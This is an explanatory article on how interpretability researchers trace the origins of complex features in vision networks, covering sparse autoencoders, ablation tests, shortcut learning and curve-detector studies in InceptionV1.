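# How interpretability methods trace where complex features in vision networks come from

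## What it means for a feature to come from simpler features

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "boat" or "tabby cat". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples, so nobody writes down a rule for recognising boats. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside the network while it runs to try to recover whatever rule the training produced.

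Researchers have found a rough progression in vision networks. Units close to the input respond to edges and colours, later ones to curves and textures, and the last ones to wheels, dog heads and whole objects. The network often builds the later features from the earlier ones, but the progression alone doesn't establish this. Features can appear in order of complexity, and respond to the same pictures, without any of them contributing to another.

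### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used images of this size from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. The network computes a first layer of new numbers from the pixels, a second layer from the first, and so on until the last layer gives one score per class. The number that a single unit, or neuron, outputs for a given image is its activation. The full list of these numbers at a layer is also called an activation, and it can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

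In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small window. The unit multiplies the numbers in the window by its weights, adds up the results and, in the usual design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. This set of weights is called a filter. The network applies the same filter across the whole image, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere. The 50-layer network of He and colleagues starts with 64 filters, each 7 pixels wide. Its later filters cover 3 by 3 positions, or a single position, of the layer below. Across the layers, the grid of positions shrinks from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7.

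Small windows add up. A unit's receptive field is the region of the photograph that can influence it, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window at layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride at layer $i$, the number of positions the window moves at each step. Three layers with windows of width 3 and strides of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer's stride is 2, the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. At the top of the 50-layer residual network, the field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph.

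A unit's receptive field can rule out some claims about what it detects without an experiment. A unit with an 11-pixel field may respond to a bit of rope, but it can't respond to a whole boat that fills the frame. A wide field is much weaker evidence of what the unit detects, because pixels near the centre reach the unit by more paths and carry more weight than those at the edge.

The 50-layer network also contains residual blocks. An ordinary block replaces its input $x$ with some function of it; a residual block computes $y = F(x) + x$, so the input passes through unchanged and the block only adds to it. He and colleagues introduced the addition because very deep networks trained badly without it. Their plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than their plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), while the residual version of the 34-layer network got down to 25.0%. For anyone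 tracing features there is a side effect: a feature that one block computes can travel on through later blocks that do nothing to it. (The paper's name for the bypass is "shortcut connection". It has nothing to do with the shortcuts discussed below, and "skip connection" is the safer term.)

### Patches, attention and the residual stream

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an image classifier can work without convolution. Its vision transformer cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels on a side. This gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, or 196 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, which has 768 numbers in the smallest model. The network adds a position embedding to every token, which is a learned vector that marks the patch's location.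 It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and predicts the label from that token's final state.

Between input and label the smallest model has twelve layers, each with two blocks:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The symbol $z$ stands for the list of tokens, and LN is a rescaling step. MSA is self-attention, which moves information between places in the image. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the image and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP block, a small two-layer network, then works on each token separately, mostly turning the information gathered there into something new.

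Both equations end by adding the old value back. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out, leaving the rescaling aside:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Because each vector in a vision transformer is a sum of terms, one can work out how much each block contributed to it. But the receptive field no longer usefully limits where a feature's inputs can come from, since attention can connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer. Spatial arrangement is also harder to see. In a convolutional filter, a preference for "sail above hull" would show up as large weights at the matching positions in the window, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all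 its spatial relations from scratch and can spread them over position embeddings and attention.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of images that the network represents, usually as a neuron or as a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighting of neurons, such as two parts neuron 5 to one part neuron 12, and the feature's strength on an image is how far the activation vector extends along it. The vocabulary goes back largely to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defines a feature as a function that gives one number per input. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the activation must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. The looser definition is more practical because nobody knows at the start of an investigation whether a candidate feature has any effect, so causal relevance should be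 tested rather than assumed.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, a convolutional network much studied in this field, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make features hard to trace, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five things could reflect any of 25 links between features.

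The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, a network can let their directions overlap and still tell them apart later. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. Like much recent work, it replaces neurons with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary.

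A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together compute a later feature or a prediction. Someone who says that a boat detector comes from a hull detector and a sail detector is proposing a small circuit.

### Three questions in one

The question "Where does this feature come from?" can mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

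- **The layer question:** at which layer does the feature become available? The usual instrument is a linear probe, a linear model that someone trains to predict a property from a layer's activations.
- **The wiring question:** which earlier features, through which weights, produce it?
- **The data question:** what in the training images made it worth learning?

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give good evidence that the layer question can have an answer when the data question has none. They made synthetic pictures in which they controlled shape, texture and colour, and trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify them. Before AlexNet was trained, a linear model could already predict the object's colour perfectly from the network's last convolutional layer. The data question has no answer in this case because the network had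 not yet learned anything from data.

Their experiments also show that the dataset alone can't answer the data question, because a feature can predict the label perfectly and still be represented less well than one that is easier to extract. Shape and colour predicted the label equally well in the training images, but colour was almost perfectly readable in the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. At some layers, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network. In the pairs they tried, the network favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training. The wiring question is separate, because knowing why a network came to represent colour doesn't reveal which weights compute it.

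### Composition and its look-alikes

A network composes a feature when it computes it from simpler features, often in a required spatial arrangement. The standard example is InceptionV1's car detector, which combines wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window with car windows at the top. To claim that a feature is composed is to claim that the earlier activations influence the later one through the network's connections, so that changing them would change it. The claim also includes any required arrangement, so wheels above windows should not count as a car.

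Much of the evidence people offer for composition is weaker than this, because it shows only that a simple feature and a complex one are correlated across many images. Three quite different situations produce that correlation.

A *shortcut* is a cue that the network uses and that co-occurs with a class in the training data, but isn't part of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A plain network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. The usual test set can't reveal this problem because it comes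 from the same source as the training set and contains the same coincidental patterns.

*Unused data structure* is a regularity in the images that can be read from a network's activations even though the network doesn't use it. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, imagine a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that always fall on a complicated curve. The network treats them as independent, but anyone who studies its activations will still find the curve and may well mistake it for a fact about the network. There is also experimental evidence for this worry. Hermann and Lampinen made images of large letters composed of small copies of other letters, and could identify either letter from the activations of an untrained AlexNet more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. After they trained the network to identify one of the two letters,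 accuracy for the other fell but stayed above chance.

Two features show *co-activation* when they fire on the same images, whether or not one feeds the other, so it can suggest a connection that doesn't exist. Olah and colleagues give the example of fur-texture and dog-body detectors, which would correlate strongly despite being importantly different. In vision transformers, the location where a feature fires can also mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that attention mixes information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature fires most strongly often isn't what caused it to fire. One feature, which they call "roaring face", might be mistaken for an open-mouth detector but also needs eyes and a nose. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that correlations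 between sparse-autoencoder features are usually relative to a particular image or batch of images, which makes it hard to tell whether a pathway drawn from them reflects what the network does on all inputs.

### A boat on a trailer

An invented example shows why no single test will distinguish these. Suppose a classifier has a hull detector at layer 5, sail and water detectors at layer 6, and a boat detector at layer 9. Nearly every boat in the training photographs is a sailing boat afloat, so all four detectors fire on the same pictures and each correlates with every other.

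Start with the suspicion that the boat detector relies on water. What settles it is a set of pictures in which boats and water come apart: a sailing boat on a trailer in a car park, and an empty sea. If the detector stays quiet for the trailer and fires for the sea, the network has a shortcut. Something like this has happened. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts how a classifier recognised boats by the presence of water and trains by rails, and warns that such a system will fail on a boat that lies on a trailer. (That classifier, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) dissected in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, was of an older type and not a neural network, but the mistake is open to both.)

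Ablation means replacing a feature's activation with zero, or with its mean or median, to see what changes. It can show that the network uses a feature, but it can't show whether that feature is a shortcut. Silencing the water detector might well lower the boat score, but so would silencing the hull detector, and hulls are not a shortcut because they are part of boats. A person has to use their knowledge of boats to judge which features belong to them.

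Suppose the boat detector passes the trailer test, but a linear probe can still detect water from the layer-9 activations with high accuracy. To test whether the network uses that information, a researcher can use ablation, which means removing the water direction from those activations, leaving the rest unchanged and observing the outputs. More photographs would help less, because replacing sea with tarmac changes the colour, texture and horizon all at once. If no output score changes after ablation, the probe was probably detecting structure in the data that the network doesn't use, although the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The researcher has to check more than the boat score, because water information that doesn't affect "boat" may strongly affect "pier" or "pelican".

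The hull and sail detectors both detect real parts of the boat, and silencing either one lowers the boat score, so both pass the earlier tests. They also fire together, but that doesn't show that the network builds the sail detector from the hull detector, which sits one layer earlier. To check this, the researcher has to silence the hull detector and measure the sail detector's response, or read the weights between the two. If the sail detector's response doesn't change, the two fire together only because boats have both hulls and sails. Measuring the boat score isn't enough, because silencing the hull detector lowers that score whether or not the hull detector feeds the sail detector.

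### A shortcut can have parts

A feature can be composed of simpler features and still rely on a correlation. In the network that fails the trailer test, the water detector may combine ripple textures, a blue-green colour and a horizontal line above them, and the boat detector may require water below the hull. This is composition, including spatial arrangement, and a perfect account of the wiring would confirm every connection, but the boat detector would still fail on a boat in a car park.

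A compositional detector also depends on correlations in the training data. A network that relies on hulls and sails learned them because they appeared in training images labelled "boat". Geirhos and colleagues argue that this kind of learning uses any feature that suffices to tell the classes apart in a given dataset, whether or not that feature defines the object. Correlation with the label depends on the data, while composition depends on the network's wiring, so the same feature can have both. A detector built from simpler features may therefore still rely on a shortcut, so finding a shortcut is not evidence that the wiring is simple.

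### The order of work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. Tracing a complex feature follows the same order. The researcher first chooses a neuron or sparse feature to trace and establishes what it responds to. The researcher then searches for the layer where it appears and the earlier features that feed into it, using the weights, single images and larger sets of images. Finally, the researcher checks that the result reflects the network and not only the data, and that the supposed parts belong to the object rather than to its usual surroundings.

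## Choosing what to trace, a neuron or a sparse feature

To trace a boat detector, a researcher first has to decide what counts as the detector. It could be a single neuron, a direction in the network's activations found using labelled photographs, or an entry in a dictionary that a second model learns from those activations. Later steps can only connect the units chosen here, so tracing the connections carefully can't fix a bad choice.

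### Neurons, labelled directions and dictionaries

Neurons take the least work to use because they are already in the network, the trained weights connect them directly, and everyone who studies the same network sees the same neurons. When a neuron responds to only one thing, there is little reason to use anything else. Neurons are harder to use when they are polysemantic or when the network spreads a feature over many of them.

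The case for tracing single neurons is even weaker in a transformer's residual stream, because little there favours one coordinate axis over another. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) make this point about language models in *Ablating Archetypes*, and the same reasoning applies to vision transformers.

To find a labelled direction, a researcher trains a linear probe on images with and without a concept, such as stripes, and takes the probe's weights as the direction. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a class score is to movement along that direction. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that someone has to name the concepts in advance, though the cues that matter may be local, entangled or specific to one dataset. The direction also picks up whatever accompanies the label. If nearly all the boat pictures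 show water, the "boat" direction will probably partly represent water.

Labels still work well when the concept is known. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise bird attributes from the activations of CLIP, a vision model that learned from captioned images. Every sparse autoencoder they tried on the same activations did much worse. A probe is the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether "striped breast" is present at a layer.

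A learned dictionary, such as that of a sparse autoencoder, is trained without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each entry responds to. It can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, and researchers have already catalogued 6,600 of them in vision transformers. Each entry is a direction in the network's activation space, so researchers can ablate it or work out its connections to other layers. The drawback is that they then study the network through a second trained model, which has its own errors and settings.

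### The TopK sparse autoencoder, step by step

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $m$ entries, usually many more than $d$. The network itself stays frozen. A TopK autoencoder processes $x$ in four steps:

1. It subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$, a learned vector that usually starts near the average activation.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives one score per dictionary entry.
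3. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero. The surviving list is the sparse code $z$.
4. It multiplies $z$ by a second matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, so this step adds up $k$ directions, each at its own strength.

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

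Training adjusts both matrices and $b_{\text{pre}}$ to minimize the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}$ over millions of vectors. The loss doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful. Researchers hope that if each activation must be rebuilt from only a few directions, the directions that give the lowest loss will be those the network itself uses.

Older autoencoders, which have no fixed $k$, set negative scores to zero and add a penalty to the loss. The penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active, but it also shrinks the strengths of those that remain. TopK avoids this shrinkage by fixing the number of active entries at $k$.

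### Two neurons, three features

Take a layer with two neurons in which the network stores three features. Fur drives only neuron 1, wheels drive only neuron 2, and water drives both:

$$d_{\text{fur}} = (1, 0), \qquad d_{\text{wheel}} = (0, 1), \qquad d_{\text{water}} = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 responds to fur and water, neuron 2 to wheels and water, and no neuron stands for water alone.

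A picture with water at strength 2 produces $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. Suppose the dictionary has already learned the three directions, the encoder uses the same ones, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero. The scores are then 1.2 for fur, 1.6 for wheel and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$ for water. With $k = 1$ the encoder keeps only the water score, and the reconstruction is $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which matches $x$ exactly. With $k = 2$ it also keeps the wheel score. The reconstruction becomes $(1.2, 3.2)$, which has a squared error of 2.56 and includes a wheel that isn't in the picture.

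Real encoders can learn to correct for some but not all of this overlap. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations from 3,072 known directions and trained autoencoders on them. The TopK autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly, but the strengths it assigned to them correlated with the true strengths at only 0.86. When the researchers kept the dictionary and solved for the best strengths separately for each activation vector, the correlation rose to 0.95.

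The example also contains an ambiguity that better arithmetic can't resolve. A picture with fur at 1.2 and a wheel at 1.6 produces the same two numbers as water at 2. With $k = 1$ the autoencoder will report water, because using sparsity means assuming that one cause is more likely than two. Exact coincidences are much rarer with hundreds of neurons, but the assumption can still be wrong, for instance when the dictionary has a single entry for a combination such as "red square".

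Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older kind of dictionary learning. It approximates a table of non-negative activations as the product of two non-negative tables, one of directions and one of strengths, so the directions can add up but never cancel. It has no encoder, so one has to solve for the strengths for each new image. In its basic form, it can't handle the residual stream, which contains negative numbers.

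### Dictionary size, sparsity and patches

Researchers usually give the size of a dictionary as a multiple of the layer's width. Published vision dictionaries range from a fraction of the width to 32 times it. A larger dictionary has room for rarer and more specific features, but more of its entries may be useless or duplicates.

The sparsity level matters at least as much. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, kept 32 entries active per vector, with dictionaries 16 times the layer's width. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, kept 20% of 12,288 entries active in their TopK autoencoders, or about 2,400 directions to reconstruct a vector of 384 or 768 numbers. With more active directions than numbers, reconstruction is easy and the sparsity constraint does little to force a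 meaningful decomposition. Klotz and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 8 to 128 with a dictionary of 1,024 entries and got the best balance of scores at 16 to 32.

The autoencoder can be trained on vectors for individual patches or for whole images. A vision transformer yields one vector per patch, plus the class token. A convolutional network yields one vector per grid position. The final grid in Sharma's aircraft classifier is 7 by 7, so each photograph gives 49 vectors of 768 numbers. Training on whole-image vectors takes less compute, and Klotz and colleagues used them because their labels describe whole images. Patch vectors are better for tracing, because checking a claim such as "wheels below windows" requires knowing where the wheels are, and that information is mostly lost in a whole-image vector.

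Training on every position takes a lot of compute, and most positions show uninteresting background, so Bozoukov used only the ten strongest activation vectors from each image. This is a reasonable way to save compute, but a dictionary trained on few background positions may describe the background badly, which is a drawback for anyone worried about shortcuts.

### The missing curve detectors

The early layers of InceptionV1 were a natural place to try dictionaries because researchers had already studied their neurons one by one. The curve detectors were among the best understood of these neurons. Each one responds to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no matching neuron.

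Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. The autoencoders used an older design with a sparsity penalty, and their dictionaries ranged from twice the layer's width in the first layer to eight times in the fourth and fifth. Gorton trained each one on 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet, sampling ten positions per image and favoring strong activations. To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at photographs that activated it at ten levels, from weak to strong. The top examples alone can mislead, because a feature may appear to respond to one thing at its strongest activations but respond to many different things at weaker ones.

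Gorton tested the curve detectors more strictly by drawing synthetic curves at many orientations and radii and measuring how strongly each neuron and each dictionary feature responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded at orientations where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps in the neurons' coverage. Someone who explained a circle detector only by its connections to curve neurons might therefore conclude that it ignores part of the circle.

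One neuron in the paper responds to curves in two very different orientations, which made it look like a clear example of superposition. The dictionary split it mainly into three features. Two of them each responded to only one of the orientations, but the third still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that this remainder was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. The trend fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the penalty favors descriptions with fewer active entries and could also split up a double-curve feature that later layers use. Testing this would require examining how later layers use the neuron's output.

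Gorton describes the work as a very early report and does not attempt a systematic count. It shows that features can exist without a corresponding neuron, but not how often this happens or what share of polysemantic neurons separate this cleanly into distinct features.

### Features spread across branches

From its fourth layer on, InceptionV1 runs several convolutions with different window sizes side by side and joins their outputs. Gorton first trained on a single branch per layer, the 3 by 3 branch in mixed3a and the 5 by 5 branch in the next layer, mixed3b, assuming that a feature would appear in the branch whose window suited it best.

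Gorton later added an appendix with an experiment that contradicted this. In a dictionary trained on all of mixed3b, no feature lay wholly in the 5 by 5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, some had almost none, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the original results still hold, but a dictionary trained on one branch will miss features that lie across several.

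Bozoukov heeded the warning and trained on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. There was still some specialisation. In mixed4d, colour features drew heavily on a 1 by 1 branch, which makes sense because colour can be read from a single position. The 5 by 5 branches tended to contain animal features, with poses and positions in mixed4b and particular species in the last two layers. The evidence is a set of examples, and calling some of them "specialised" is an overstatement. One feature that Bozoukov counts as specialised has only about 40% of its weight in the 5 by 5 branch. That is a lot for a small branch, but anyone tracing the feature's inputs through that branch alone would miss most of them.

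### Testing a feature by removing it

A dictionary entry whose top images all show blue feathers may or may not be what the network uses to recognise a blue jay. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue that an interpretation is only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and watches the output. Their test has six steps:

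1. Encode the activation $x$ as a sparse code $f$ and decode it to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the chosen feature in $f$.
4. Decode the changed code to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back, so that $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x$ and on $x'$ and compare.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. If the change consists of setting feature $j$ to zero, the algebra reduces to

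$$x' = x - f_j d_j$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ its direction. Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place, so a change in the output comes from the edit and not from a poor reconstruction.

The researchers trained 24,576-entry dictionaries on 100 million patch vectors from the eleventh of twelve layers. For birds, they used CLIP with a linear classifier that identified 200 species with 79.9% accuracy. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction for one photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed a prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. A second experiment used DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images alone, with a linear model that labels every patch of a scene. When they removed a "sand" feature from all patches, the label for the beach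 changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

These are good demonstrations, and the wrong answers are the kind we would expect if the feature works as claimed. But the examples are selected, and Stevens and colleagues give no success rate. The test also doesn't show what the feature is built from, since it only measures the feature's effect on the output.

Sharma's aircraft study adds two useful controls: suppressing a random feature, and passing activations through the autoencoder without suppressing anything. One feature in the study responds mainly to rear landing gear, sometimes to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. Labeling it "landing gear" and then tracing where landing gear comes from would be misleading.

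### Scoring features against human labels

To go beyond examples, Klotz and colleagues compared features with existing labels for 312 bird attributes in the CUB dataset and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They counted a feature as "on" if its activation was above zero. For each attribute, they looked for the features whose on-off pattern best matched the labels, as measured by the $F_1$ score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Because one concept may be divided among several features, their method could combine up to three and count the concept as present if any of them was on. They subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, since a large dictionary will match some labels by chance.

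A good match is still only a correlation, so they also edited photographs with an image generator. In one set a single attribute of a bird changes, such as a breast going from solid to spotted; in the other an object disappears from a scene. After checks by classifiers and people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. The features matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off, which gives a score of

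$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in the on-off state. The edits aren't perfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

The two scores can diverge. For TopK autoencoders on the bird data, the match with labels kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had entries that matched the labels without tracking the attribute itself. For example, the top four images for one feature that matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but not all of them contained a ball.

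Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their advice may not generalize well. They trained on one vector per image, and CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs. For two of the four types of autoencoder, the test error on CUB rose with dictionary size, which looks like overfitting. However, results also declined with dictionary size on the much larger COCO, and the decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. These findings don't show that the 24,576-entry dictionary Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 million patches is too large.

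### Metrics that disagree

Most papers on vision dictionaries report quantities that are easier to compute, rather than edits or annotations. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether these quantities agree with one another. They trained three types of autoencoder on three vision models and three datasets, for 27 combinations, and computed the usual measures, including how well the dictionary reconstructs activations ($R^2$), how many entries are active, and how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another. Another of these measures, the monosemanticity score, measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other.

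The researchers added an automated interpretability score, adapted from work on language models. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over an image. A language model reads the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images and proposes what the feature detects. The language model then reads captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts the activation in every square. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. As a check, they shuffled the captions, and the score fell to about zero.

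They also gave the same two tasks to people. After exclusions, 16 participants remained, and each judged two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, human and machine scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This correlation is encouraging, but a study of two rather obvious features can't validate the score for difficult ones.

| Type of autoencoder | Active entries (of 12,288) | $R^2$ | Monosemanticity | Automated score |
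|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the common metrics don't correlate with one another or with the automated score. Three pairs did correlate above 0.6, but two of those went in the unexpected direction. For instance, sparser codes came with dictionaries whose directions were more alike. In the table, matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and subtracts it before choosing the next, has the best automated scores but the worst monosemanticity.

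Part of this disagreement comes from how the metrics work. The monosemanticity score, as computed in the study, divides by the number of all image pairs, so a sparse feature, which fires on few images, scores low however alike those images are. Another metric, the share of feature pairs that ever fire together, was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to correlate with anything. Two of the three types of autoencoder were also barely sparse. The study is therefore weak evidence about well-tuned dictionaries, but much better evidence that good reconstruction is almost no indication of whether a person can understand the features. The monosemanticity score is also suspect because it barely changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one.

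The same study also compared features with neurons, and found a modest advantage for features in the final layer of DINOv2. The ReLU dictionary's features had an average automated score of 0.35 there, against 0.28 for the model's own neurons. At layer 2 both averaged 0.30, although most of the neurons there gave no usable score.

### Dead, split and unstable features

Some failures are visible without labels. A *dead* feature fires on no image, which wastes its place in the dictionary. In one autoencoder that Bozoukov cites, trained on a language model, only 12 million of the 34 million entries were alive. Common remedies are to use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, as Bozoukov did, or to add a loss term that trains dead entries to reconstruct the leftover error.

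*Splitting* means that one concept is divided among several entries. Choi and colleagues found an entry for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 entries, and with 12,288 entries their method found six in its neighbourhood, for things like fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. They present this as finer detail, and it may be, but a researcher who asks where "golden retriever" comes from could get a different answer from each dictionary. In *absorption*, which is harder to notice, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that a specialised feature covers, so a "dog" feature might not activate for retrievers. Ablating it would then have no effect on retriever pictures, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use dog features there.

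The most troubling failure is that retraining can change the dictionary. Choi and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP several times with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Of the 12,288 entries in a standard ReLU dictionary, only about 4,000 had close counterparts in the other runs (a cosine similarity above 0.7). Their method, which solves for the strengths of each vector separately throughout training and penalises near-duplicates among entries that fire together, raised the number to about 9,000 but took more computation. Agreement across runs is useful because, in their synthetic data, dictionaries that agreed more also came closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90.

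Autoencoders can also appear stable across training runs because the runs start from the same dictionary. Archetypal autoencoders, which build every direction as a mixture of real data points, had a reputation for stability, but Brzozowski and Chung noticed that the published runs all shared an initial dictionary. They measured the distance between two trained dictionaries, using DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. The distance was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal ones with their shared start, but it fell to 0.068 when ordinary autoencoders were given the shared start. Most of the stability had come from the starting point, though one class of images is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

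Before spending weeks tracing one feature, a researcher can take the small precaution of training the autoencoder two or three times from different random starts and choosing a feature that appears each time. This rules out some accidents of training, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because a regularity in the photographs would also appear each time.

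## Establishing what a feature responds to

A dictionary entry can appear in every training run and respond to masts, even though the photographs that activate it most strongly all show boats. A researcher who labels it a boat detector and searches the layers below for hulls will find connections to poles and ropes instead. Those connections are real, but the wrong label may lead the researcher to conclude that the network recognises boats without using their hulls.

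Researchers have three main ways to check the label given to a unit, which may be a neuron, a dictionary entry or a channel (the outputs of one convolutional filter across the image). They can look at photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, compute an image that activates it as strongly as possible, or draw simple pictures and measure how its response changes as they vary one property at a time. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used all three on ten neurons in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 in *Curve Detectors*. The work took months, though they had expected it to take a week.

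### Photographs from the whole range of activations

The quickest check is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, and look at the top few. Cammarata and colleagues studied one neuron most closely, number 379 in its layer. Many of its top images show clocks, so someone who looked only at these images might call it a clock detector.

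The top images are also a tiny sample of the neuron's behaviour. It fires in only 11% of cases, and far more often weakly than strongly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore picked images at random from every level of activation, including the negative values that the network sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves near one orientation, and the weak ones from flawed curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Around zero, most images had straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This orderly decline, with no second kind of object appearing partway down, is good evidence for the label "curve detector".

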